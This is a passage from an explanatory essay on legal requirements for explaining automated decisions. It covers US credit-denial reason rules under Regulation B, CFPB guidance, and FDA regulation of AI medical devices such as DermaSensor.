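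Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring understanding. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for organisations to interpret the outputs, and the people who oversee a system must understand what it can and can't do. People can have this knowledge without being able to follow the system's calculations.

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle the applicant to the specific main reasons. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, so a plausible justification made up afterwards would break the law. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The official sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income",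 which would be an acceptable reason for our applicant even though it doesn't tell her how much debt to pay off.

Lenders also have some freedom in which reasons they give. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender that uses a scoring system compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison can change the answer. If the average applicant resembles the ordinary borrower in the Shapley example, the bank refused our applicant mainly because of her debt. Now suppose that applicants who only just pass typically have the same debt ratio as she does, but earn 5.4 times their rent, while she earns 3.4 times hers. Compared with them, her problem is entirely her rent. The bank could give either reason and still describe its model accurately.

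The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal agency for these rules, told lenders in 2022 that they must give specific reasons however complex their models are. This duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it remained in force when the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau set out to remove a different protection, which can make a lending policy unlawful if it affects protected groups unequally, even without intent to discriminate. Without that protection, lenders would still have to give reasons but would have less incentive to check their results for hidden proxies.

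For medical devices, by contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a device is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI devices take the second route, which often doesn't require a clinical trial, so the evidence can be much weaker than that from a study like the Swedish trial of breast screening. A developer may also get advance approval for a plan to update its model, if the plan sets out the intended changes and how the developer will test them.

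In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious mole. In its main study, of about 1,000 patients, it flagged 96 percent of skin cancers but also about four in five of the harmless growths. The developer did not have to explain how the device reached each result, but it had to agree to further testing on groups with few melanomas in the original studies. Robbins notes that a mole-screening model he discusses worked less well on dark skin, and argues that this is a performance fault that explaining the model's outputs would not address.

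American law gives developers one incentive to provide reasons. Since 2016, software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software, and meets certain other conditions. Developers can sell a program that meets these conditions without the FDA checking its results. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that diagnoses moles from photographs is still subject to the FDA's rules even if it gives reasons for its diagnoses.
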